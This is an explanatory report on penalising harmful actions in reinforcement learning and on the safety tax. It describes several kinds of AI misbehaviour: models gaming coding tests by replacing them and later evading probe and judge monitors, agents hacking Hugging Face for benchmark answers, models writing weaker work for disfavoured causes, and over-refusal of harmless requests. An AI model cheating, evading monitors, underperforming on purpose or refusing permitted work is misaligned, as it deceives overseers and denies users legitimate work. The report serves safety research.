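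When the researchers multiplied γ by the classifier's raw probability instead of applying a threshold, immorality rose to 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%. Without the threshold, a harmless command with a harm probability of 0.2 loses two points. Graded scores are useful when they measure how severe a harm is, but these measured how unsure the classifier was.

The penalty barely reduced how much of the games the agents completed, but they completed very little even without it. The human expert did far more harm in total because finishing a game sometimes requires it. An agent good enough to reach the puzzles that require harm would have to give up points to avoid it, so this result is weak evidence of how much the penalty would lower a capable agent's score.

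### Why reward shaping did worse

Suppose killing the lizard has a Q-value of 3 and the only alternative, walking away, has a Q-value of 1. The agent chooses each command with a probability proportional to *e* raised to its Q-value, so it kills the lizard 88% of the time. Deducting 0.5 from the reward for killing lowers the first Q-value to 2.5 once the agent has learned from it, and the agent still kills the lizard 82% of the time. Policy shaping lowers that Q-value to −7, and the probability of killing the lizard falls to 0.03%.

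Reward shaping also takes effect more slowly than policy shaping. The agent has to commit an immoral act, receive the penalty and update its estimates before its behaviour changes, whereas policy shaping works from the first step. In the experiment, policy shaping reduced immoral actions throughout training. That would matter a great deal for an agent that learns on live systems, where mistakes made during training can harm people.

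The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because a deduction of 0.5 is small next to rewards of several points. A larger one might have closed much of the gap. Reward shaping can also take the consequences of an action into account, an advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier in policy shaping reads only a short sentence such as "I pull the lever." If the lever drops a cage on someone, only a penalty applied afterwards can reflect that. The researchers suggest combining the two methods.

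Unlike reward shaping, which builds the penalty into the agent's own estimates, policy shaping requires the developer to keep the classifier running for as long as the agent is in use. Policy shaping leaves the reward unchanged, so the agent may still value killing the lizard highly.

### Penalties during training and afterwards

MACHIAVELLI is a larger benchmark of 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of options. It labels deception, killing, theft and other violations, as well as seeking power and reducing other characters' wellbeing. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) re-tested an existing training-time penalty on ten of the games and compared it with their own method, which needs no retraining.

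The training-time penalty lowers Q-values with the same kind of rule as in Jiminy Cricket, using separate scores for immorality, power-seeking and harm to wellbeing. The newer method takes an agent trained only for points and mixes its choices with those of a classifier:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

The agent decides alone when α is 0, and the classifier decides alone when α is 1. The table gives violations and power-seeking relative to an agent that chooses at random, and points as a percentage of the maximum.

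| Agent | Ethical violations | Power-seeking | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Trained for points only | 162 | 164 | 29.7 |
| Penalty during training | 106 | 106 | 27.7 |
| Shaping in use, α = 0.5 | 100 | 96 | 15.6 |
| Shaping in use, α = 1 | 95 | 88 | 11.9 |

Training for points alone made the agent commit many more violations than random play. The training-time penalty removed about nine-tenths of this excess and lowered the agent's score by two points. Shaping the agent's actions during use, with α at 0.5, removed all of the excess but also lost about 80% of the points the agent had gained over random play. Mujtaba and colleagues present their shaping method as better aligned, which is true of the totals, but a developer who can retrain would probably prefer the training-time penalty.

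A likely reason is that an agent penalised during training can look for harmless ways to score. When the penalty is applied after training, half of the mixture comes from a classifier that doesn't take winning the game into account. The mixture also doesn't ban any action. If the trained agent chooses to kill with a probability of 0.9, the mixture still gives killing a probability of at least 0.45 when α is 0.5.

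Shaping in use does better against a single chosen harm. Each shaped agent targeted one type of violation, and the totals are averages over these agents. Shaping against deception with α = 0.5 reduced it from 142 to 79, compared with 98 for the training-time penalty. Shaping could suit a developer whose customers want different standards from the same agent. But suppressing one harm can increase another. Across the shaped agents, less killing tended to go with more deception and spying, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games.

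Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the method, steering agents trained with the penalty back towards violations. Their rates of deception, killing and intended harm came close to those of the agent trained only for points. Anyone who controls how an agent selects its actions can therefore undo much of the penalty's effect without retraining, as with refusals in open-weight language models.

### Scoring the steps of a language-model agent

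Both game agents choose from a short list of actions, which makes it easy to lower the value of each one. A language-model agent writes its commands token by token and could write almost anything, so developers usually put the penalty in the reward instead. This is risky because, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), every term added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit.

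Developers must decide which of an agent's steps to score. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains an agent that searches the web before it answers. A judge model classifies each query as safe or unsafe, and the agent gains or loses reward accordingly, on top of the reward for its final answer. The software applies the deduction to the token that ends the query, which links the penalty to the step that caused it. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the judge instead reads the whole sequence of reasoning and tool calls, so an agent can lose reward for looking up someone's private records even if its final answer is polite.

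That reward has three parts. The judge awards up to 3 points for alignment, correct formatting earns up to 2, and a turn of *L* tokens loses (*L* − 400)/400 points if it is longer than 400 tokens. A turn of 1,600 tokens therefore loses 3 points, as much as perfect alignment can earn. Developers should check any combined reward this way, because a minor term can unintentionally outweigh the safety term.

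*RUBAS* (2026) argues that a single pass or fail is too coarse for agents, and separately scores tool use, the arguments passed to each tool, the quality of the response and task completion. An agent that chooses the right tool but runs it on the wrong folder can then still get credit for its choice of tool.

### Penalties and screening in a coding task

The most detailed experiments on penalising language models for their actions concern cheating on programming tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. Cheating on a test is milder than most of the wrongs in the games, but researchers can check for it exactly.

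In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems. Code earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. A flaw in the grading let the model get full marks for a wrong solution by replacing the tests with its own, though nobody told it to do this.

An earlier version of the experiment, from December 2025, used three training runs for each method. The model almost never tried to cheat before training. After 200 training steps without a penalty, it cheated on 79% of problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the tests.

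The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor, the person or program that flags cheating. A penalty takes 3 points from a flagged answer's reward, while screening leaves the answer out of the training update. Under the training algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

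Suppose a group contains one correct answer, two wrong ones and one cheat.

| Answer | Reward minus average, no monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| Wrong (each) | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Cheat | +1.5 | −0.75 | left out |

Without a monitor, training reinforces the cheat as much as the correct answer. A penalty makes the cheat less likely, whereas screening only stops training from reinforcing it.

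With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Screening did slightly worse because it removed successful cheats but not correct solutions that also replaced the tests. Those solutions still earned full marks, so the model kept replacing tests, which sometimes led to cheating. Both methods produced models that were slightly better at programming than those trained on the same problems without the flaw. The researchers did not expect this and could not explain it.

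The same problem is a reason for a monitor to flag failed attempts too. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *HACKTRACE* for Qwen3-8B, which had up to three turns to write, run and revise code. If the model deletes a failing test and another test still fails, the cheat gets no reward, but the monitor still flags it. A strong penalty based on the monitor cut the share of passing solutions that were cheats from 82–91% to 1–5%. The monitor reads activations that the model already computes as it writes, so it needs no second language model and adds only milliseconds.

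However, Jiang and colleagues had to tell the model to make the tests pass by any means, because only 0.9% of its attempts contained a shortcut under a neutral prompt. Their result shows that a penalty can override an instruction to cheat, but not that it can stop a model that has learned to cheat on its own.

There is also some evidence that the effect spreads to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a larger penalty on one kind of puzzle reduced cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two separate programming tests, from 0.38 to 0.15 and from 0.14 to 0.03. Penalties and the removal of cheating examples from the fine-tuning data beforehand both preserved honest performance better than inoculation prompting did. A developer has to remove the examples only once.

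### What inaccurate monitors cost

A monitor that makes mistakes can leave cheating profitable. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and its errors are random. A cheat gets 0.5 points when the monitor catches it and 3.5 when it doesn't, so it earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. That is more than the 0.5 points for an honest wrong answer. If the model can solve a problem with probability *s*, an honest attempt earns

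$$0.5 + 3s - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.2 + 3s$$

where the last deduction is for the one honest attempt in ten that the monitor wrongly flags. Honesty pays better only if *s* is above 20%, which is about the model's average success rate at the start of training. On the harder problems, the model has something to gain from cheating even though the monitor nearly always catches it.

With a penalty of 4 instead of 3, cheating receives an average reward of −0.1 and an honest attempt 0.1 + 3*s*, so the average is always higher for honest attempts. But a correct solution that the monitor wrongly flags then receives −0.5, less than a wrong solution that it does not flag.

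Inaccurate monitors damage coding skill because GRPO gives one reward to the whole answer, so a wrong penalty lowers the probability of everything in it, including good code. A screening mistake only wastes an example, as a masking mistake does in pretraining. In the December experiment, when monitors were equally accurate, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties.

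Screening can also fail badly when the monitor discards too many answers. In one run, it discarded more than half of them. The cheats it missed then made up a large part of what was left, and cheating took over within a few steps. A language-model judge had similar trouble, catching most cheats but classifying only about half of all answers correctly. Using the judge as a penalty still held cheating back, while two of the three runs that used it for screening ended in cheating. Coding skill suffered with both methods.

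However, a monitor's overall accuracy can be misleading. A probe that was right only 80% of the time during training eliminated cheating in all three runs. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, the model turned to cheating in one of three runs, for an average cheating rate of 15%. The probability of missing a cheat explains much of the difference. The simulated monitor missed one cheat in ten by design. In the runs with the probe, the model produced at most three successful cheats out of about 51,000 answers, so almost all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms on honest work. The probe may also have detected early signs of cheating before the behaviour was established. However, each monitor was tested in only three runs, and the outcomes differed in just one.

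### Why the first results did not hold up

Wong and colleagues repeated the work in 2026 with ten runs for each method and twice as many training steps. This time, most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty ended in cheating. The main change to the probe was that they trained it on general examples of deception instead of examples of this particular cheat, which is closer to the position of a developer who doesn't know what to look for.

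The penalty was unlikely to work even if the model had never learned anything about the new probe, because the probe caught only 51% of cheats in a test before training. At that detection rate, with a penalty of 3, cheating earns about 2 points on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.3 if the model solves 35% of problems, as it did around the time cheating rose sharply.

But the models also learned to evade the monitors. They first used cheats that the probe already missed, and later their activations shifted so that the probe no longer detected the rest. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges, which weren't used in training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same answers. A developer who keeps a second judge out of training to check the first therefore can't assume that the second will be unaffected.

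The simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as the real ones, even at 70% accuracy, because random errors give the model no pattern to learn. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work. The more capable judges they tried scored about the same beforehand but worked better during training.

In the same study, weak penalties had no effect, and stronger ones suppressed cheating but made evasion more likely. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers that scored low on the probe.

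Screening with probes worked better than the earlier results suggested. It did not shift activations, because the model cannot learn from discarded answers how to satisfy the probe, but some runs still cheated in ways the probe missed. Screening with judges gave no benefit. The two experiments favour penalties when the monitor is accurate and specific to the harm, and screening when the monitor is a general-purpose probe.

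Easier problems also reduced cheating. When the model could solve about half of them at the start, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the standard set, and cheating began about 70 steps later. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an honest attempt becomes more attractive as the success rate rises.

Wong and colleagues then tried these improvements on two less artificial problems. One was a medical chat task in which the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. Combining a more sensitive monitor and easier questions with either screening or a better judge reduced this agreement by 22 or 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty credit. The combination lowered medical accuracy little or not at all.

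The other task rewarded detailed biographies too generously, so the model invented facts. An improved judge cut the share of such biographies by 86 percentage points, but an improved probe cut it by only 9. Even with the judge, a checker could confirm only 32% of the claims, compared with 49% for a model trained with the original, balanced reward. A developer who can find the fault in the reward should correct it before relying on a monitor.

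### Adding penalties as new faults appear

All of these monitors look for something that the developer has described in advance. Dynalize, a method from October 2026, instead searches for new faults while training is under way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, start with a reward model trained on human preferences and subtract a fixed amount for each fault a reply contains:

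$$R = R_{\text{model}} - \lambda\,(h_1 + h_2 + \cdots + h_n)$$

The first term on the right is the reward model's score, and *n* is the number of penalties active at that point in training. Each *h* is 1 if a judge finds that fault in the reply and 0 otherwise. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so a reply with four faults loses 2 points. Near the end of training, the reward model gave an average reply in their counselling task about 1 point.

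Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for recurring faults in those that the reward model scores highly. It can propose a penalty only if it finds examples from at least two prompts, and a separate check rejects proposals that duplicate existing penalties. At most one penalty is added to the list each time, and a penalty is removed when none of the sampled replies trigger it. The search runs in the background, but a smaller judge model checks every reply, which adds to the computation needed for training.

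The method produced 20 penalties when the researchers trained a model with 35 billion parameters to reply to counselling patients. The penalised faults included asking several questions at once, explaining the science behind an exercise nobody had asked about, and telling patients what they had realised before they said it themselves. Without the penalties, about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay". The average reply had more than four of these faults without the penalties and fewer than two with them. In a second task, writing short stories, almost every story from the model trained without penalties eventually contained the word "galactic".

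| Training | Counselling benchmark (1 to 6), best | Counselling, late in training | Story benchmark (0 to 100), best | Stories, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score while the quality of the replies declined. The penalties prevented most of that decline, and the best result with them was better than the best without them. The same language model proposed the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method, but two other graders gave the same ranking.

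Baldo and colleagues also improved the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 pairs of replies with and without the faults to its training data. The policy then found different faults to exploit, and quality declined again. This is a good reason to keep looking for problems during training, since a corrected reward model will probably have other weaknesses.

Nobody has shown that the method works on harmful actions. The faults it found are common and mostly matters of style. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one reply out of a thousand, independently of the prompt. The search requires examples from two different prompts in the same sample of 32 replies. The chance of this is about 0.05% per sample, or 2% over the 40 or so samples in a training run, so the search would almost certainly miss the behaviour. A developer could require only one example for serious harms, but this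 would lead to more mistaken penalties. Someone would also have to review the list of faults, because otherwise a language model would decide what counts as a fault without any agreed standard.

### How far this carries over to current agents

The game results apply least to current agents. The agents tested on Jiminy Cricket were small networks that completed under 4% of it. In the MACHIAVELLI re-test, the language-model agents ran on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and scored little better than random play. Current agents can finish long software projects, so they will more often reach a point where the harmful route is also the quickest. Penalties will therefore probably reduce their performance more than they did in the games. Developers still have to choose between judging an action beforehand and judging its consequences. A check before an agent deletes files can prevent the loss, but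 only a later review can find that an apparently harmless change to a database cut off access to a hospital's records.

The coding experiments are closer to current practice, since developers train agents on programming tasks with automatic tests. Wong and colleagues also mention an incident in which agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Reward hacking is one proposed explanation. But their own experiments used a flaw that the researchers had planted and a 4-billion-parameter model that did not reason step by step. A more capable model may find flaws that nobody knows about, and may learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

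Most moral harms are also harder to check than cheating at programming. A developer can use hidden tests to determine whether a solution works, but has no comparable way to determine whether an agent's email to a customer was misleading. The near-zero rates achieved with a perfect monitor are therefore a best case. A developer can get a more realistic estimate by sampling actions from the training run, having people label them, and measuring what share of the harmful actions the monitor misses and what share of the harmless ones it flags. The developer can then use those two rates and the size of the reward in the calculation used above for cheating, which gives a first indication of whether the penalty is large enough. The developer should repeat the measurement as training continues, because the monitors' error rates in these experiments changed along with the model.

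## Measuring what a penalty costs

A penalty that reduces harmful outputs can also make a model worse at ordinary work. To measure this safety tax, a developer runs the same capability tests before and after safety training and subtracts one average score from the other:

$$\Delta = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

If the average score *C* falls from 60% to 55%, Δ is −5 and the tax is 5 points. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the tax to zero whenever the score rises. This is reasonable for one model but biases an average over many. If safety training had no effect and scores moved up or down by 2 points at random, the average tax would be 1 point instead of zero.

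### What a fair comparison needs

Both scores have to come from the same starting model. Ideally the developer also trains a second copy on harmless data with the same amount of compute, because any further fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing skills.

A test's token limit can also affect the results. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) allowed each model 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% despite its training in long reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had no such training, scored 57.4%. Many of the longer answers probably reached the limit before they were finished. Under such a limit, safety training that shortens a model's reasoning could raise its score without making it more capable.

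Small tests add noise. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that many of these papers use, has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Results also vary between training runs, so a developer should repeat the whole training run and not just the test. Few developers do this kind of checking. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

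Capability scores also need safety scores beside them, since a developer can get a tax of zero by doing no safety training at all.

### How much reasoning models can lose

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, once with each of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain has long reasoning written by another model. The table gives percentages.

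| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the model had gained from its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and left the model more harmful than it was before its reasoning training.

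Two other 32B models showed a similar pattern, each losing about 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, one lost just one point, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other lost 8 points and became slightly more harmful.

It is unclear how much ability the models actually lost. DirectRefusal contains only short reasoning, so a model trained on it may just have learned to reason briefly about everything, including mathematics. The main comparison also lacks a copy of the model trained for equally long on harmless text. The standard of harm is strict too. One of the "harmful" questions that Huang and colleagues discuss asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, so some of the apparent gain in safety may be a loss of harmless answers.

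### Refusals of harmless requests

Accuracy tests miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because few models refuse a mathematics problem. Sun and colleagues measured it in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with three sets of harmless prompts, many of which sound harmful. The model refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. When the researchers added harmless prompts to the training and rewarded the model for answering them, it refused 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate. The model's average score on two safety tests rose from 51.7 to 99.0 with safety training alone, and from 51.7 to 96.1 with the added prompts.

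These rates overstate how often an ordinary user would be refused. If one request in 50 resembled the test prompts and the model answered all the others, a 22.3% refusal rate on those prompts would mean refusing about 0.4% of all requests. Most of the people affected would be those whose work involves sensitive subjects.

The choice of test prompts can also determine whether a developer detects an increase in over-refusal. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on harmless prompts from two collections, before and after safety training. The model refused 1.1% of the XSTest prompts both times, but its refusal rate on the WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.5% to 11.3%.

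A single combined score can also hide over-refusal. Fu and colleagues' score is 1 minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful answers and two for over-refusal. A model that refused every request would give no harmful answers and score 0.6, about the same as the 0.598 that Qwen3-0.6B scored before they trained it.

### Less varied and poorer work

The training objective described earlier shifts probability towards replies that score well, so some loss of variety is expected. In the car-theft example, the chance that two replies to the same request are of the same kind rises from 38% before training to 85% at λ = 4. Much of this increase is intended, because it comes from removing harmful replies. To find the unintended part, a developer has to measure how varied the replies to harmless requests are before and after training.

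Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured output diversity by having each model write 16 replies to every prompt. Their score averages measures of how close the replies are in meaning, whether one implies another, and how often they reuse the same word sequences. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, with four preference-based methods and found similar overall diversity for all four. Earlier research they cite found that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning does. Neither result isolates the effect of a safety penalty. Janiak and colleagues, for instance, mixed safety data with ordinary instructions during training.

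A model can also comply with a request but do the work badly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave seven models harmless writing tasks, such as essays and translations, presented as competition entries. In one version of the prompt, a sponsor would fund a harmful cause if the entry won. The neutral version had no sponsor. After the researchers removed refusals, a panel of judge models compared the remaining texts without seeing the stakes.

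Excluding ties, texts written for the harmful cause won 40.5% of comparisons, whereas equal quality would give 50%. The effect was strongest for grant proposals, which won 29.9%. For essays and reports on technical incidents, the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no effect. Mentioning a sponsor was probably not the cause, since a model's work was no better with an outcome it preferred than with no outcome.

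Zhou and Ackerman did not compare models before and after safety training, so a penalty is only one possible explanation for their results. Some people would welcome weaker work for a harmful cause, but a model could mistake a legitimate charity for a harmful one. The charity might then get a weaker grant proposal without anyone noticing, because a drop in quality is not visible to the user as a refusal is. A test that counts refusals would record full compliance.

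### Labels, judges and computing time

The training run itself can take little computation. Huang and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on eight H200 processors to train on DirectRefusal, and 15 for SafeChain because its texts are longer. At the other extreme, Sun and colleagues trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 for 500 steps on 1,024 processors, and also needed GPT-4o to grade the replies.

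Human labels are a recurring cost because a model's behaviour changes as it trains. Every two weeks, Reflection AI collected new ratings of its models' replies to 200 to 300 prompts. Five annotators judged each pair of replies, making at least 1,000 judgements per round. Safety was one of nine qualities they rated, so the penalty accounts for only part of this expense.

Penalizing a model for drifting from its reference model also slows training, because the software has to run both models. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured 129 seconds per training step with the usual drift penalty and 94 without it.

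### Training on the model's own words

One explanation for the tax is that safety examples usually come from people or another model, and learning to imitate an unfamiliar style may disturb the model's reasoning more than learning to refuse does. Xie and colleagues tested this with distribution-grounded refinement. They asked s1.1-7B to rewrite each piece of safety reasoning, and then each answer, in its own words. If a rewrite was too long or contained comments about the rewriting task, they kept the original. They then trained the model on the resulting texts in the ordinary way.

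Before safety training, s1.1-7B had an average reasoning score of 57.8% and answered safely 38.3% of the time. The table shows both figures after training on three datasets.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
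| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss on DirectRefusal and more than half of it on R1-ACT, but only a fifth on STAR-1. The model still lost at least 9 points on every dataset. The large gains came from the two datasets whose reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Rewriting probably broke up that repetition, so the familiar style may not explain all of the improvement.

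Fu and colleagues argue that training on text in the model's own words is still not enough if that text was fixed before training began. Fine-tuning gives every token of a fixed reply equal weight, but the first few tokens usually determine whether the model complies or refuses. In their method, on-policy self-distillation, the model writes a new reply to each request during training. A frozen copy of the model receives the same reply, along with an instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. At every token, the software compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and adjusts the model in training to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's.

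If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 as its first word and the instructed copy gives it 0.02, the correction is large. Later in the reply, both may give "the" a probability of 0.9, and no correction is needed. *EOPSA* (2026), a follow-up, found that about 80% of the training signal came from about 8% of the tokens, and its method trains only on the tokens that matter for safety.

The method relies on the instruction making the frozen copy safer. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They compared the method with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on refusals the model wrote in advance. Both methods used prompts from the same source. The table gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and coding, and the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

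| Model | Reasoning before | With ThinkSafe | With self-distillation | Harmful answers before | With ThinkSafe | With self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7% | 44.3% | 48.0% | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4% | 67.8% | 72.0% | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 83.3% | 86.6% | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2% | 57.6% | 60.9% | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% |
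| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% |

The average tax was 3.5 points with ThinkSafe and 0.4 with self-distillation. Qwen3-8B's gain is less impressive than it looks because it came entirely from the two coding tests, for which each model wrote only one answer per problem. Its math and science scores fell slightly. Over-refusal rose in all five models, from under 2% to between 4% and 12%.

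### Protecting other skills from the update

Niu and colleagues locate the problem in the direction of each training step instead of the text. Their method, null-space constrained policy optimisation, allows only changes to the parameters that leave the model's processing of general tasks as it was. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *W*. The researchers ran 1,000 ordinary questions about common sense, mathematics and code through the model and collected the inputs to each layer in a matrix, *K*. If a safety update Δ*W* satisfies Δ*W* *K* = 0, then

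$$(W + \Delta W)K = WK$$

and the layer's output for those questions does not change. For example, suppose mathematics problems always produce the input (1, 0), and safety training would add (3, 4) to one row of the weights. This would change the output for mathematics by 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The method removes the part of the update that affects mathematics and leaves (0, 4). The output for mathematics then stays the same, while a harmful request with the input (0, 1) still gets a change of 4. If harmful requests produced the input (1, 0) too, there would be nothing left to train with.

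Real inputs vary at least a little in every direction, so the researchers ignore directions in which the general questions vary very little. The protection is therefore approximate and depends on which questions they collected, but the results were still good.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama3-8B before | Llama3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 13.8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
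| SORRY-Bench, harmful answers | 41.9 | 19.5 | 34.2 | 16.8 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 81.7 | 82.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 71.7 | 71.7 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| AlpacaEval, following instructions | 94.4 | 94.3 | 96.2 | 93.2 |

The usual penalty on drift also protected capability, but it made the model considerably less safe. Without either form of protection, the model became safe but lost capability. The projection added about 8 seconds to a training step for Qwen, much less than the penalty on drift added.

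Both models had already been through their developers' safety training, so the table shows how adding more changed their scores. None of the 14 benchmarks measures over-refusal. Niu and colleagues describe their error margins as the variation over three runs, but Qwen's margins on GSM8K match the standard error expected from the number of questions alone. For example, a score of 81.65% on 1,319 questions has a standard error of 1.07 points, which is the margin they report. The margins may therefore be a poor measure of how much training runs differ.

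Sun and colleagues use a less restrictive rule in SAVeR². At each step they calculate one update to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety update. With a reasoning update of (1, 0) and a safety update of (−1, 2), the safety update becomes (0, 2). A safety update of (1, 2) would stay the same because it also helps reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the adjusted safety update doesn't reduce reasoning performance. The remaining error is smaller and grows with the square of the step size.

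When several reasoning examples are available, the method keeps those that conflict least with safety. This preserves more of the safety update but leaves out the skills that most need protection.

Average capability scores rose from 45.9% to 47.4% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 73.4% to 73.8% in one with 14 billion, but fell from 65.5% to 64.8% in one with 7 billion. Some individual test scores changed more. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Sun and colleagues give only one capability score for the 671B model, on MMLU, which fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

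Safety training for these models included mathematics and coding practice that the starting models did not get, and this practice could have masked a loss in performance. Removing the projection but keeping the practice lowered the 7B model's MATH-500 score from 93.1% to 90.6%, so the projection does seem to help. The 7B scores appear to come from the version that refused 47.7% of the harmless prompts, because the safety results reported with them are identical to that version's. The small performance loss and the lower over-refusal may therefore come from two different models.

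### Beam's two teachers

Reflection AI avoided some of this conflict by training two models separately, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for safety, helpfulness and conversation. It then used them as teachers for a third model, which became Beam. This student model began with supervised fine-tuning on examples from both teachers, then wrote its own replies while one of the teachers supplied target probabilities for every token. The safety teacher supplied them for all safety tasks, and the reasoning teacher for all mathematics, coding and search tasks. For following instructions and working with long documents, the software picked a teacher at random for each reply.

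The student scored slightly below the capability teacher on AIME 2026 (96.9% against 97.3%) and GPQA Diamond (90.0% against 90.2%). It scored lower on one software engineering test (40.2% against 43.4%) and higher on another (67.1% against 62.2%). These differences don't isolate the safety tax, because the student also learned conversation and other skills from the second teacher. To measure the tax, Reflection AI would have to merge another student in the same way without the safety tasks.

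The measured drawback is that the model refuses more harmless requests. Reflection AI reports changes from the safety teacher's reinforcement learning and from the merger. If each change is relative to the previous stage, the two stages together raised refusal of harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by about 1.6%. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on refusals, so these figures leave out any earlier drop in compliance.

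The size of the safety teacher made a larger difference. In an early version, Reflection AI increased it from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and method the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Reflection AI also penalised unwarranted refusals in the reward for helpfulness. It gave more weight to the automatic flags that agreed most often with human labels, which is a sensible way to limit the damage from wrong flags.

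Merging also risks producing a student that imitates one teacher or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt. Reflection AI put hard reasoning problems into casual conversations and found no significant loss of accuracy. But models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the second teacher. For safety, the important case would be a harmful request that looks like a routine coding task.

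A different form of merging also worked well in an older study by Lin and colleagues, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Reinforcement learning from human feedback had made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Of the remedies the researchers tried, model merging, which usually means averaging the parameters of two models, worked best, though a small loss remained.

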